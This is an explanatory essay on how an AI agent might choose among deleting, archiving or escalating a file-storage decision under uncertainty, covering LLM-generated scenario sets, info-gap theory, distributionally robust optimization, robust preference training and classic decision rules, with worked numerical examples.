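*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, a 2026 study, used an OpenAI model to write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents do people's jobs. Forty-five workers rated a sample 3.70 out of 5 for usefulness, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated the whole collection 3.38. The researchers picked a judge from another company because models tend to score their own writing too generously, which is also a good reason not to let the storage agent grade its own scenarios. But these ratings apply to one scenario at a time, so a collection could score well even if half of it repeated the other half or if it left out a whole kind of accident.

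*Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* (2026) also automates selection. A language model writes many mathematical versions of a task, and a judge ranks them by how well they fit the task's description. The method keeps the highest-ranked versions whose combined probability of being generated passes a threshold. If a designer used this method to choose scenarios, that probability would measure how readily the language model produces a scenario, which can be very different from how likely the scenario is to happen. The scenario with the forgotten payroll script would probably score low on both probability and fit, because the model would seldom generate it and a request to free up storage wouldn't mention payroll.

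### Many scenarios, few ideas

Suppose the agent writes ten scenarios. In eight, a colleague needs the files, each time for a different reason. In another, the files are under a legal hold, and in the last, nobody wants the folder. If the agent then reports that its plan survives nine of the ten scenarios, the company will think it has tested the plan more widely than it has.

Researchers dispute whether language models are especially prone to this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and give answers similar to one another's. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found much of that evidence weak, partly because it lacked a comparison with human answers. They still found a lot of repetition. When they asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers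 compared time to a river. Metaphors are very different from storage policy, but *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar convergence in proposed solutions to problems, with models from different companies heavily favoring digital technology. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less variety than a designer hopes.

Schaeffer and colleagues measure variety with an effective number of ideas. If *s* is the share of answers that express a given idea, the effective number is

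exp(−Σ *s* ln *s*),

where the sum runs over all the ideas. Ten equally common ideas give 10. The storage agent's ten scenarios, with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, give 1.9. Among the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the effective number was 6.23, but it fell to 1.86 when they left out answers that offered a menu of several metaphors. This suggests asking for several different scenarios at once instead of asking for one scenario many times. The team also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse.

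Deleting scenarios that sound alike is riskier. In *Artificial Hivemind*, between 20 and 32 percent of pairs of answers with different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity, so a filter set at that level would delete good scenarios along with the duplicates. It makes more sense for a planner to compare consequences. It would then merge stories that have the same payoffs for every action, however different they sound, and keep nearly identical stories separate if a detail such as a lawsuit changes the payoffs.

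### Absurd scenarios and missing ones

A single far-fetched scenario can also determine the decision. Suppose the agent imagines that moving or deleting this folder will crash the company's whole network, at a loss of 100,000 points. A planner that judges each action by its worst case will ask a person about the folder, and about every other folder for which it can imagine a similar scenario. A planner that averages over scenarios will do the same if it gives the crash a probability above about 1 in 1,900.

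A designer can detect this by removing each scenario in turn and checking whether the choice changes. However, the test also picks out scenarios that should influence the choice. In the original table, a worst-case planner asks a person because of the legal hold and would archive without it. The designer needs another criterion to separate the lawsuit from the network collapse, and the best candidate is evidence. In the climate-policy study that Lempert uses to explain RDM, the analysts kept only futures in which their model reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. They also ruled out any future in which new technology spread faster than it ever had before. Mid-century emissions still differed by up to a factor of ten across the remaining 1,611 futures.

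But a filter based on the past also removes events that have never happened. Human planners had this problem long before language models did. Lempert cites a US commission that in 1999 reviewed twenty studies of national security scenarios and found that all of them extrapolated from current concerns. The commission itself warned of a terrorist attack on the scale of September 11, 2001. He also cites a survey of twenty-two scenario studies, which found that none of the studies using simulation models considered a surprise.

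A missing scenario is hard to detect because nothing in the results shows that it is missing. When Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied this compensation from 0 to 100 percent of the losses, along with sixteen other uncertain quantities. Lempert and colleagues report that at almost any level of compensation above zero, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion.

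Computers can help by searching for counterexamples. The climate-policy team reached its conclusion by studying six of its model's thirty uncertain inputs. It then searched the others for a plausible future that would overturn the result, and found none. An agent could do this for every plan with little effort. The search can't find anything outside the thirty inputs, though. Similarly, a search by either agency would have missed the insurance error if its model had no input for what Congress might do.

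The most direct test is to generate scenarios from a past starting point and compare them with what happened next. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) did this with a planning program that works from explicit rules and doesn't use a language model. Starting from relations among six countries on January 1, 2021, the program generated every distinct outcome it could reach within five events. The resulting eight scenarios put five of the fifteen pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that did go to war by the start of 2026. That is impressive, although the researchers wrote the rules after those wars had begun. A second set of scenarios, about shipping, included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but missed the production stops that followed in January 2024. Since the program lists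 everything its rules allow, the omission must come from the rules or the five-event limit.

The same test is less convincing with a language model, because the model's training data may describe the outcome. A company could instead use its own unpublished incidents. It could give the agent a description of a system as it stood a week before an accident and check whether the agent's scenarios include the accident.

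### A flaw that every run shares

Even a well-chosen set of scenarios is of little use if the simulator is wrong. When ChatGPT wrote a simulator for another of the planning problems, about a town polluting a lake, Pei and colleagues found three errors in the code. One gave the wrong random distribution for the pollution that enters the lake naturally, and another gave the wrong threshold for the lake's collapse under the default settings. The same errors would have been present in every scenario run through that code, so running more scenarios wouldn't have revealed them. The researchers caught the errors by testing individual parts of the code. They could also compare the output with a standard version of the problem, but a company planning something new wouldn't have one.

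A language model used as the simulator can also fail to anticipate what other people will do, a subtler flaw that its runs can share. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders that take effect together. A small model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on records of human games. When it saw every player's orders, it predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1 percent of the time. When it saw only one player's orders, as a real player would, its accuracy fell to 20.8 percent overall and 1.8 percent in the phases where armies move and fight. The latter was about the same as a rule that assumes all the other players do nothing. Larger models and longer histories helped little.

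The models also overestimated how often plans would succeed. This error is particularly bad for RDM, because the method depends on the simulator to show where a plan fails. If the simulator leaves out the colleague who opens the folder halfway through the deletion, the agent can change every other assumption and the plan will still look safe. Replaying past deletions, including some that went wrong, can reveal such a flaw if the simulator receives only the information the agent had at the time.

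## Setting how far to depart from a best estimate

Robust decision making varies its assumptions widely without treating any of them as the best guess. But the storage agent does have a best guess, which is a 4 percent chance that someone needs the files soon and a 1 percent chance of a legal hold. Both figures may be off, but ignoring them would waste some evidence. Two methods start from such an estimate and allow for larger and larger errors around it. Info-gap theory fixes the result a plan must achieve and finds how large an error the plan can tolerate. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) fixes how large the error may be and chooses the plan with the best worst case.

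### Fixing the requirement

In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (2001), Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, represents uncertainty as nested sets, the smallest of which contains only the best estimate. A number α, the horizon of uncertainty, gives the size of each set. The planner doesn't need to know the true value of α or the probability of anything inside a set.

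For the storage agent, let *p* be the chance that someone needs the files soon, and keep the chance of a legal hold at 0.01. The set *U*(α) then contains every possible value of *p* within α of 0.04. If *V*(*a*, *p*) is the expected value of action *a*, the theory defines two functions:

robustness(*a*, *r*) = the largest α for which *V*(*a*, *p*) ≥ *r* for every *p* in *U*(α)

opportuneness(*a*, *w*) = the smallest α for which *V*(*a*, *p*) ≥ *w* for some *p* in *U*(α)

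Here *r* is the requirement and *w* is a windfall, a result better than the planner expects. High robustness is good, and so is a low opportuneness value, because a small surprise could then bring the windfall.

Suppose the company requires an expected value of at least 70. Deleting is worth 95 − 300*p*, which falls to 70 when *p* reaches 0.083, so deleting tolerates an error of about 0.043 in the estimate of *p*. Archiving is worth 79 − 20*p* and tolerates an error of 0.41. Asking is worth 30 and never meets the requirement. The agent therefore archives. Choosing the plan that meets a stated requirement over the widest range of errors is called robust satisficing.

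| Required expected value | Error that deleting tolerates | Error that archiving tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.010 | none |
| 78 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| 75 | 0.027 | 0.16 |
| 70 | 0.043 | 0.41 |

The two robustness curves cross at a requirement of about 77.9, above which the agent deletes. Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, proves for a class of linear models that curves cross this way exactly when the option with the better estimate is also more sensitive to error. Deleting has the better estimate, 83 against 78.2, but each percentage point of error in *p* reduces its value by 3 points, against 0.2 for archiving.

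So the requirement determines how bold the agent is. If a manager demands 80, the agent deletes, even though nothing about the files has changed. The rule also ignores how far a plan falls short. If *p* turned out to be 0.14, deleting would be worth 53 and archiving 76.2, but an agent that needs 80 counts both as failures.

Opportuneness favors deleting. The expected value of deleting would reach 90 if *p* were 0.017, only 0.023 below the best estimate, whereas archiving can never be worth more than 79. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between plans of similar robustness.

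### Fixing the radius

DRO plans against an ambiguity set, here every distribution *Q* within a radius ε of the estimate *P*. The planner solves

max over *a* of min over *Q* with *D*(*Q*, *P*) ≤ ε of E_Q(payoff of *a*),

where *D* measures distance and E_Q is the expected value under *Q*. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) describes this as a marriage of stochastic programming, which works with probabilities, and robust optimization, which guards against the worst case.

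The simplest distance is total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For deleting and archiving alike, the most damaging move takes probability from "unused" and puts it on "legal hold". Each unit moved costs deleting 500 points and archiving 100, so the lowest expected values, for a radius up to 0.95, are

delete: 83 − 500ε

archive: 78.2 − 100ε

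ask: 30

The agent deletes when the radius is below 0.012, archives when it is between 0.012 and 0.482, and asks a person when it is above 0.482. A designer would have to believe that nearly half the probability might be in the wrong column to justify asking.

A radius of zero leaves only the estimate, which makes the agent an averaging planner. A large enough radius admits every distribution over the columns, and then the agent plans for the worst column. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) gives the same two limits for balls around past data. (An agent that acts over many steps also needs a set for what may follow each action.)

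An info-gap planner can use the same balls as its nested sets. At a radius of 0.03, archiving guarantees 75.2 and deleting guarantees 68, so a DRO planner archives. An info-gap planner that requires 75.2 also archives, because archiving meets that requirement up to a radius of 0.03 and deleting only up to 0.016. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) proves that the two methods agree when the requirement equals the best guarantee available at the chosen radius, provided that this guarantee gets strictly worse as the radius grows.

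They also give cases where info-gap and the worst-case rule don't match. If two plans have the same sudden jump in loss at the same radius, info-gap can rank them as equally robust even though one always has a lower loss. If two plans have no loss at the chosen radius but one stays at zero loss out to a larger radius, the worst-case rule ranks them equally, while info-gap favors the one with the larger zero-loss radius.

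Troffaes and Gosling's example also shows that accepting a larger expected loss can, oddly, lead to more testing. Border officials must decide how many of 250 imported animals to test, and an undetected infection costs 10 million units. If the officials accept an expected loss of 0.5 million, info-gap recommends testing 2 animals, which keeps the expected loss within that limit for infection rates up to 0.02 percent. If they accept 3 million, it recommends testing 10, which keeps the loss within the limit for rates up to 0.15 percent. Testing increases because the method uses all of the extra allowed loss to tolerate a higher infection rate.

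### Choosing a distance

The measure of distance determines which errors count as small. Divergences compare two distributions one outcome at a time and have the form Σ *P*ᵢ φ(*Q*ᵢ/*P*ᵢ), where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0. Relative entropy uses φ(*t*) = *t* ln *t*, and total variation uses φ(*t*) = |*t* − 1|/2.

A Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Suppose the designer puts "unused" and "needed soon" one step apart, and "legal hold" five steps from both. Moving probability to "needed soon" now lowers deletion's expected value the most for a given radius, by 300 points per unit.

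| Distance | Agent archives from | Agent asks from |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.012 | 0.482 |
| Relative entropy | 0.0025 | 1.58 |
| Wasserstein, with these steps | 0.017 | 2.41 |

A radius is meaningful only for a specified distance measure. At a radius of 0.01, the agent archives under relative entropy but still deletes under the other two measures. The worst-case distributions also differ. At the radius where the agent switches to archiving, the worst distribution for deletion under total variation raises the chance of a legal hold to 2.2 percent and leaves "needed soon" at 4 percent. Under relative entropy, it raises both, to 1.5 percent for a legal hold and 5.0 percent for "needed soon."

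The table can also include the forgotten payroll script, with a payoff of −1,000 for deleting and 20 for archiving, and an estimated probability of zero. With relative entropy, the script's probability stays at zero at every radius, which *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) attributes to φ(*t*)/*t* growing without limit. *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) states the problem for divergences in general, but total variation is an exception. With total variation, adding the script lowers the radius at which the agent starts archiving from 0.012 to 0.0048.

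A Wasserstein ball can also include the script, but the script's effect depends on how far away the designer places it. At twenty steps, it wouldn't affect the switch to archiving. The designer has to judge these distances, since there is no natural distance between a lawsuit and a payroll run. Wasserstein distance is better suited to quantities such as waiting times or prices. If past delays were 3 and 7 days, a relative-entropy ball around those records allows only those delays, while a Wasserstein ball also allows 4 or 8. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* compared the two kinds of ball, with each radius set to cover the true distribution with more than 95 percent probability, and found the Wasserstein worst cases more realistic.

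A ball can also contain distributions that nobody finds plausible. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* adds constraints on the order of probabilities, because a Wasserstein ball alone may lead to excessively costly plans. The storage agent could add the constraint that a legal hold is no more likely than someone needing the files soon. With total variation, the radius at which the agent asks a person then rises from 0.482 to 0.783.

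### Letting data set the radius

Suppose the estimate came from 2,000 earlier folders that had also sat untouched for ninety days, of which 1,900 were unused, 80 were needed soon and 20 were under legal hold. If the new folder comes from the same source, statistics can say how far the true probabilities are likely to be from these shares. For three columns and *n* folders, a standard bound on the total variation distance is

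chance that the distance is at least ε ≤ 6 × exp(−2*n*ε²).

The 6 is the number of ways to choose one or two of the three columns. Setting the right side to 0.05 gives a radius of 0.035, so the agent archives instead of deleting. It could delete only with about 16,600 folders, enough to reduce the guaranteed radius to 0.012.

Such guarantees have to hold for any true distribution, which makes them loose. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) finds the guaranteed radius too conservative in practice and recommends choosing one by bootstrapping or cross-validation. A simple bootstrap draws 2,000 folders at random from the company's records, with replacement, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the shares vary. About 95 percent of the draws would fall within 0.010 of the recorded shares. With that radius the agent deletes, but with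 the guaranteed radius it doesn't. Both radii are reasonable, but the guaranteed one seems the better choice here because a deleted file may be gone for good.

Neither radius covers a change in the source. More records shrink both toward zero, but they don't help if the company has just been sued for the first time. Nor do they cover the earlier doubt about lawyers' habits, which could move the posterior by 0.038. (A designer who distrusts distances can instead cut a set out of a posterior by keeping its more probable models.)

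### Sniedovich's objection

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, is a longtime critic of info-gap theory. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he first disputes that the theory is new. He describes a game in which the planner chooses a plan and a horizon α, and an opponent then chooses any value in *U*(α). The planner scores α if the plan still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. The planner's best score equals the highest robustness, so info-gap is a special case of Wald's maximin.

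His more serious objection is that the analysis is local. Deleting tolerates an error of 0.043 whether *p* could be at most 10 percent or could be almost anything. He proves that, in general, the answer stays the same however large the full range of possibilities is, as long as the range extends slightly past the point where the best plan fails. Yet the theory is meant for severe uncertainty, when the estimate is likely to be badly wrong, and he sees no reason to judge plans by how they perform near a bad estimate. In his example, an investor divides money between two assets and requires a return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the info-gap choice is to put 60 percent in the first asset. If both estimates are 20, the choice is an even split, and its calculated robustness is almost twice as high. An investor with no reason to prefer one pair of estimates therefore has no basis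 for choosing between the two portfolios.

*A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that info-gap robustness is the same as the radius of stability, a well-established measure of how far a value can move before a system stops meeting its conditions.

Ben-Haim (2010) concedes that an info-gap planner's choice can always be described as maximin after the fact, by assuming a suitable belief about the horizon. But he denies that the two rules always choose the same plan when the planner already has such a belief. Suppose the storage agent thinks that *p* is off by at most 0.10. A worst-case planner would archive, because archiving guarantees 76.2 and deleting guarantees only 53. An info-gap planner that needs at least 80 would delete, because archiving would fall short of 80 even if the estimate were correct.

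He answers the locality objection by saying that the nested sets usually grow without limit and that the method doesn't assume the estimate is right, but measures how wrong it can be before the plan fails. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult*, he adds that confidence is justified only near the estimate when robustness is low, but over a wide range when it is high. He also points to "proxy" theorems, under which a more robust plan is at least as likely to succeed as a less robust one, even though the planner doesn't know the probabilities.

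The argument over maximin is mostly about terminology. Sniedovich's proof is correct, but a planner in his game is rewarded for a large horizon, while an ordinary worst-case planner cares about the payoff, so the two planners can act differently.

Sniedovich has the better argument on locality. An unlimited family of sets doesn't help if the comparison stops at the first failure. The proxy theorems do answer him in some cases, including the storage example when *p* is the only uncertain number. There, archiving meets a requirement of 70 for every *p* up to 0.45, while deleting meets it only up to 0.083. Archiving therefore succeeds whenever deleting does, so it is at least as likely to succeed under any distribution of *p*, and moving the estimate wouldn't change that. But the agent could have compared 0.45 with 0.083 directly, without an estimate.

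When two probabilities are uncertain, the starting estimates can determine which plan tolerates more error. Suppose the agent could also check a list of lawsuits and delete the folder only if it isn't on the list, for payoffs of 90, −210 and 40 in the three columns. Suppose too that the estimated chances of "needed soon" and "legal hold" can each be off by up to the same amount, and that we still require an expected payoff of at least 70. If the estimates are 4 percent for "needed soon" and 1 percent for "legal hold", archiving tolerates an error of 6.8 percentage points and checking the list tolerates 2.1. If they are 1 percent and 9 percent, archiving tolerates only 0.7 points and checking the list tolerates 3.6. Archiving does better when the main risk is that someone will need the files, and checking does better when the main risk is a lawsuit. If the estimates are wild guesses, this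 comparison can't reliably show which plan to choose.

Other critics objected to the same gap. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) quotes Keith Hayes and colleagues, who object that users of the theory informally rely on judgments of plausibility, which its premise rules out. Preferring the plan with the larger horizon does seem to require assuming that values near the estimate are more plausible than distant ones. The dispute was still going on when Sniedovich (2022) reviewed a later account of the theory.

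An agent should use robustness as a warning. Telling a person who knows the company that "this plan fails if the chance is above 8.3 percent" is useful even if the estimate is poor. The agent should rank plans by the same number only if the ranking stays the same under other estimates that fit the evidence.

### Whether DRO avoids the same objection

DRO also considers only a neighborhood of an estimate, so it is open to the same criticism if its designer chose the radius by intuition. The problem is also harder to notice in DRO. Info-gap reports how much error a plan tolerates and leaves someone to judge whether that is enough, while DRO builds that judgment into the radius and outputs a single recommended action.

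A radius based on data is an improvement because it comes with a claim about where the truth lies. With the 2,000 folders, the agent can be 95 percent confident that the true distribution is inside the larger ball, if the new folder is like the old ones. But Sniedovich could fairly reply that if the estimate is this good, the uncertainty was never severe.

Unlike relative entropy, total variation takes account of the worst outcome in the table even if the estimate gives that outcome no chance, as the payroll column showed. This protects the agent against an outcome that someone listed and then dismissed, but not against one that nobody listed.

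A designer who has no good way to choose a radius can consider every radius at once. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026), which deals with predictions that lack calibrated error bounds, analyzes a form of satisficing that sets a target for performance under the best estimate, then limits how fast the worst case may fall below that target as distance from the estimate grows. With total variation as the distance and a target of 78, the smallest limit that holds at every radius is about 495 points per unit of distance for deleting and about 100 for archiving, so the agent chooses archiving, which has the smaller limit. The designer no longer has to choose a radius but still needs a target and an estimate to measure distance from. If the target is 80, archiving misses it even when the estimate is exactly right, and the agent deletes.

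### Training language models with DRO

Machine learning researchers have mostly used DRO during training, where the training data is the estimate, to guard against users who differ from that data. Group DRO, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied in neural networks in 2020, divides the examples into groups and minimizes the loss on the group where the model performs worst. Used alone, it helped large networks little, because a network that fits every training example perfectly has no worst group in training. It raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks when combined with stronger regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its examples so closely.

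Recent work applies the idea to human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, of which a person preferred one. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, the loss is

−ln σ(β × (ln(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)))),

where π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability under a reference model, usually the model before this training, β is a scale, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts toward preferred answers. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the robust version, which chooses the model with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. As it points out, the kind of set, and not just the radius, determines which changes the model is protected against.

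*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this to avoid needless caution. It argues that more data will settle which prompts and answers are typical, but not what people prefer, because preferences are noisy. So it allows for error only in the preferences. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the designer allows an error of ten percentage points. Ordinary DPO, if it could fit this pair perfectly, would give A a preference of 70 percent. The robust version would give it 60 percent, which is the best fit to the worst case in that range. If 55 percent preferred A, the range would include an even split, and the model would learn no preference. Ignoring such weak majorities is sensible when they are noise, but it also discards real preferences.

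*TPO* (2026) guards against changes in the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferences at the same time. It reports results comparable to or better than ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions under several kinds of shift, so the extra protection doesn't always produce a clear gain. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) works on a finer scale, using relative entropy or a related divergence to build its sets around short spans of text. It compares five training methods on mathematics and coding problems that differ from the training data. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes a related approach that learns several reward models to represent people with different preferences, then trains the language model to raise the lowest reward.

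These methods can't correct preference labels that are all wrong in the same direction, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* also notes. If the people who rated the storage agent's answers all liked quick deletions and none had dealt with a lawsuit, a small ball around their ratings would contain only slightly different versions of the same mistake. Robust training also doesn't determine how the agent makes later choices, so a model trained this way could still act as an averaging planner and delete the folder.

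## Choosing a decision rule for a set of scenarios

Deleting, archiving and asking each do best in one column of the storage agent's table, so the agent needs a decision rule as well as a set of scenarios. A decision rule is a way to rank actions that have several payoffs each. The well-known rules give different results even for this small table.

| Rule | What the agent compares | Delete | Archive | Ask | Choice |
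|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Lowest payoff | −400 | −20 | 30 | Ask |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 430 | 50 | 70 | Archive |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.6 on the best payoff | Mix of best and worst payoff | −100 | 40 | 30 | Archive |
| Satisficing, 50 required | Scenarios that meet the requirement | 1 | 2 | 0 | Archive |
| Satisficing, 25 required | Scenarios that meet the requirement | 1 | 2 | 3 | Ask |
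| Smooth ambiguity, scale 100 | Average with a penalty for spread | −17.5 | 77.4 | 30 | Archive |
| E-admissibility | Is it best under some weighting? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any |
| Maximality | Does no other action beat it under every weighting? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any |

An averaging planner with the original posterior deletes the files. No rule in the table requires that, at least with these settings.

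### Judging by the worst case

Maximin, which goes back to Abraham Wald, picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest. It needs no probabilities, and it guarantees the agent 30 points as long as the true scenario is on the list. But it ignores each action's other payoffs. If archiving a folder under legal hold earned 29 points instead of losing 20, the agent would still ask, giving up 50 points when the files are unused to gain one point when they are under legal hold.

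Irrelevant payments can also change the agent's choice. Suppose the company has insurance that pays 60 points whenever a folder turns out to be under legal hold, whatever the agent did with it. The lowest payoff for archiving rises to 40 and the lowest for asking stays at 30, so the agent now archives instead of asking. In 1951 the mathematician John Milnor listed conditions for rules that choose without probabilities, including one that forbids this kind of switch, and showed that no rule meets them all.

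Maximin also fails when the worst scenario is equally bad whatever the agent does. If the agent adds the server-room fire to its set, all three actions have the same lowest payoff, and the rule allows any of them, including deletion.

With a credal set, the agent compares each action's lowest expected value instead of its lowest payoff. For the storage committee, the lowest expected values are 64.4 for deleting, 74.4 for archiving and 30 for asking, so the agent archives. If it used maximin over the three columns, it would ask.

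The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this version its axioms in 1989. Three of them are standard: the agent can rank all its options consistently, small changes in probability don't cause jumps in its preferences, and an action that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two are more particular:

- Certainty-independence: mixing two actions with the same sure payoff doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third action.
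- Uncertainty aversion: if two actions are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Ellsberg's urn shows why someone might accept the second axiom. The chances of drawing black and of drawing yellow are unknown, but someone who flips a fair coin to choose which to bet on has exactly a one-third chance of winning. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies all five axioms exactly when it ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. This set is derived from the agent's preferences, though, so a designer can't use the theorem to determine which set the evidence supports.

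### Judging by regret

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best available action is smallest. The hopeless fire doesn't affect the choice, because no action could have done better. The insurance payment doesn't either, because it raises every action's payoff by the same amount.

Minimizing regret also gives an agent a reason to use information. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) studies a person who must form a belief from a signal without knowing how the signal was produced. The paper rejects maximin because it gives a trivial answer, whereas regret penalizes the person for ignoring a signal that might have been very informative. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) likewise finds that training with distributionally robust optimization doesn't guarantee low regret under every distribution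 in its ambiguity set.

The weakness of regret is that an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the storage agent could also hire outside lawyers to review the folder, for payoffs of −50, −50 and 60. This option is terrible unless there is a legal hold, and its own largest regret is 150. But it raises the best payoff under legal hold from 30 to 60, so the largest regret for archiving rises from 50 to 80, while the figure for asking stays at 70. The agent switches from archiving to asking because of an option it doesn't take. Removing an option can also change the ranking. If an administrator blocks deletion, then without the lawyers, archiving and asking tie at 50.

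Choosing by regret is awkward for an agent that generates its own options, because adding an option can reverse its choice between the earlier ones. A designer who uses regret should at least fix the set of options before comparing them and leave out actions the agent would never be allowed to take.

Minimizing the worst regret can also favor randomizing. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds this for treatments that might help or harm, where randomizing balances the worst regret from treating against the worst regret from not treating. The storage agent's 70–30 mixture of archiving and asking has the same purpose. Randomizing is reasonable across thousands of folders, but it is harder to explain to a court asking what happened to a single folder.

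### Rules between averaging and the worst case

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed mixing optimism with pessimism. If *w* is the weight on the best payoff, an action scores

*w* × best payoff + (1 − *w*) × worst payoff.

When *w* is zero, this rule is maximin. The storage agent asks when *w* is below 0.5, archives when it is between 0.5 and 0.95, and deletes above that. The rule uses only each option's best and worst outcomes. Archiving earns 60 if someone needs the files soon, but its score would be the same if it lost 20 in that scenario.

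*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) makes the corresponding objection for sets of distributions. Two policies may do equally well at the optimistic and pessimistic extremes while one does much better under moderate assumptions. The Hurwicz rule ignores this difference, and it can choose the other policy if that policy is slightly better at one extreme.

The smooth ambiguity rule of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, uses every model. The score of an action *f* is

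Σ μ(π) × φ(E_π[*u*(*f*)]),

where π is a probability distribution the agent considers relevant, μ(π) is the agent's weight on it, *u* is utility, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ bends downward, a low expected value under one model hurts more than an equally high one under another helps.

For the storage agent, let each column be a model, let μ be the original posterior, and let φ(*x*) = −exp(−*x*/τ), where a smaller τ means more caution. Converted back into points, the scores favor deleting at τ = 1,000 (79.7 against 78.1 for archiving), archiving at τ = 100, and asking at τ = 10 (30 against 26.0 for archiving). The agent's beliefs are the same throughout. Klibanoff and colleagues regard this separation of beliefs from attitudes as a key feature of their model. (With columns this simple, the rule looks just like ordinary dislike of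 risk. The two differ when the models themselves contain probabilities, because φ applies to the expected value under each model and not to each outcome.)

The smooth ambiguity rule requires the designer to supply μ, a probability for every model. Someone with good grounds for those probabilities might not have needed a scenario set. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the rule an axiomatic foundation and study the special case of an agent who believes that data can eventually reveal the true model. That belief suits ambiguity better than misspecification. Researchers have also disputed whether thought experiments like Ellsberg's create paradoxes for the rule. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* argues that the rule handles them naturally and that they show some of its strengths compared with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

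### Counting the scenarios in which a plan is good enough

With a scenario set, a robust satisficing agent can choose the plan that is good enough in the most scenarios, without measuring distance from an estimate as info-gap theory does. The choice depends on how many points count as good enough. The storage agent chooses to ask when the requirement is between −20 and 30 points, to archive when it is between 30 and 60, and to delete when it is between 80 and 100. Between 60 and 80, archiving and deleting tie, although deleting can lose 400 points and archiving can lose only 20.

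The result also depends on how the designer divides up the scenarios, even if the division reflects no new information about the folder. Suppose the agent can check the list of lawsuits before deleting, with the same payoffs as before (90, −210 and 40), and the company requires a payoff of at least 35. Checking and archiving each succeed in two of the three scenarios. If the designer splits "legal hold" into "lawsuit" and "government investigation", checking wins by three to two. If the designer splits "needed soon" into "needed by accounting" and "needed by marketing", archiving wins by three to two.

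Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing as a norm for long-term policy, and their main worry is similar. Its defenders in robust decision making distrust precise probabilities, but choosing the plan that succeeds in the most scenarios is the same as giving every scenario equal probability and maximizing the chance of success. The worry also arises when the set contains probability distributions. To say that a plan does well under most of them, the analyst needs a way to measure shares of the set, and that measure looks like a probability over probabilities. Savage argued that averaging the distributions with these second-level probabilities would give a single distribution, which the method was supposed to avoid.

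Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply for sets of distributions. If the evidence supports only an imprecise opinion, no single member of the set is correct, so measuring part of the set doesn't give the probability that the correct member is there. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because advocates of robust decision making often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. They also concede that the reply doesn't work for ordinary scenarios, since exactly one of those is true. That seems right, and it applies to the storage agent's table. A designer who counts columns should acknowledge using equal probabilities and ask whether they are sensible.

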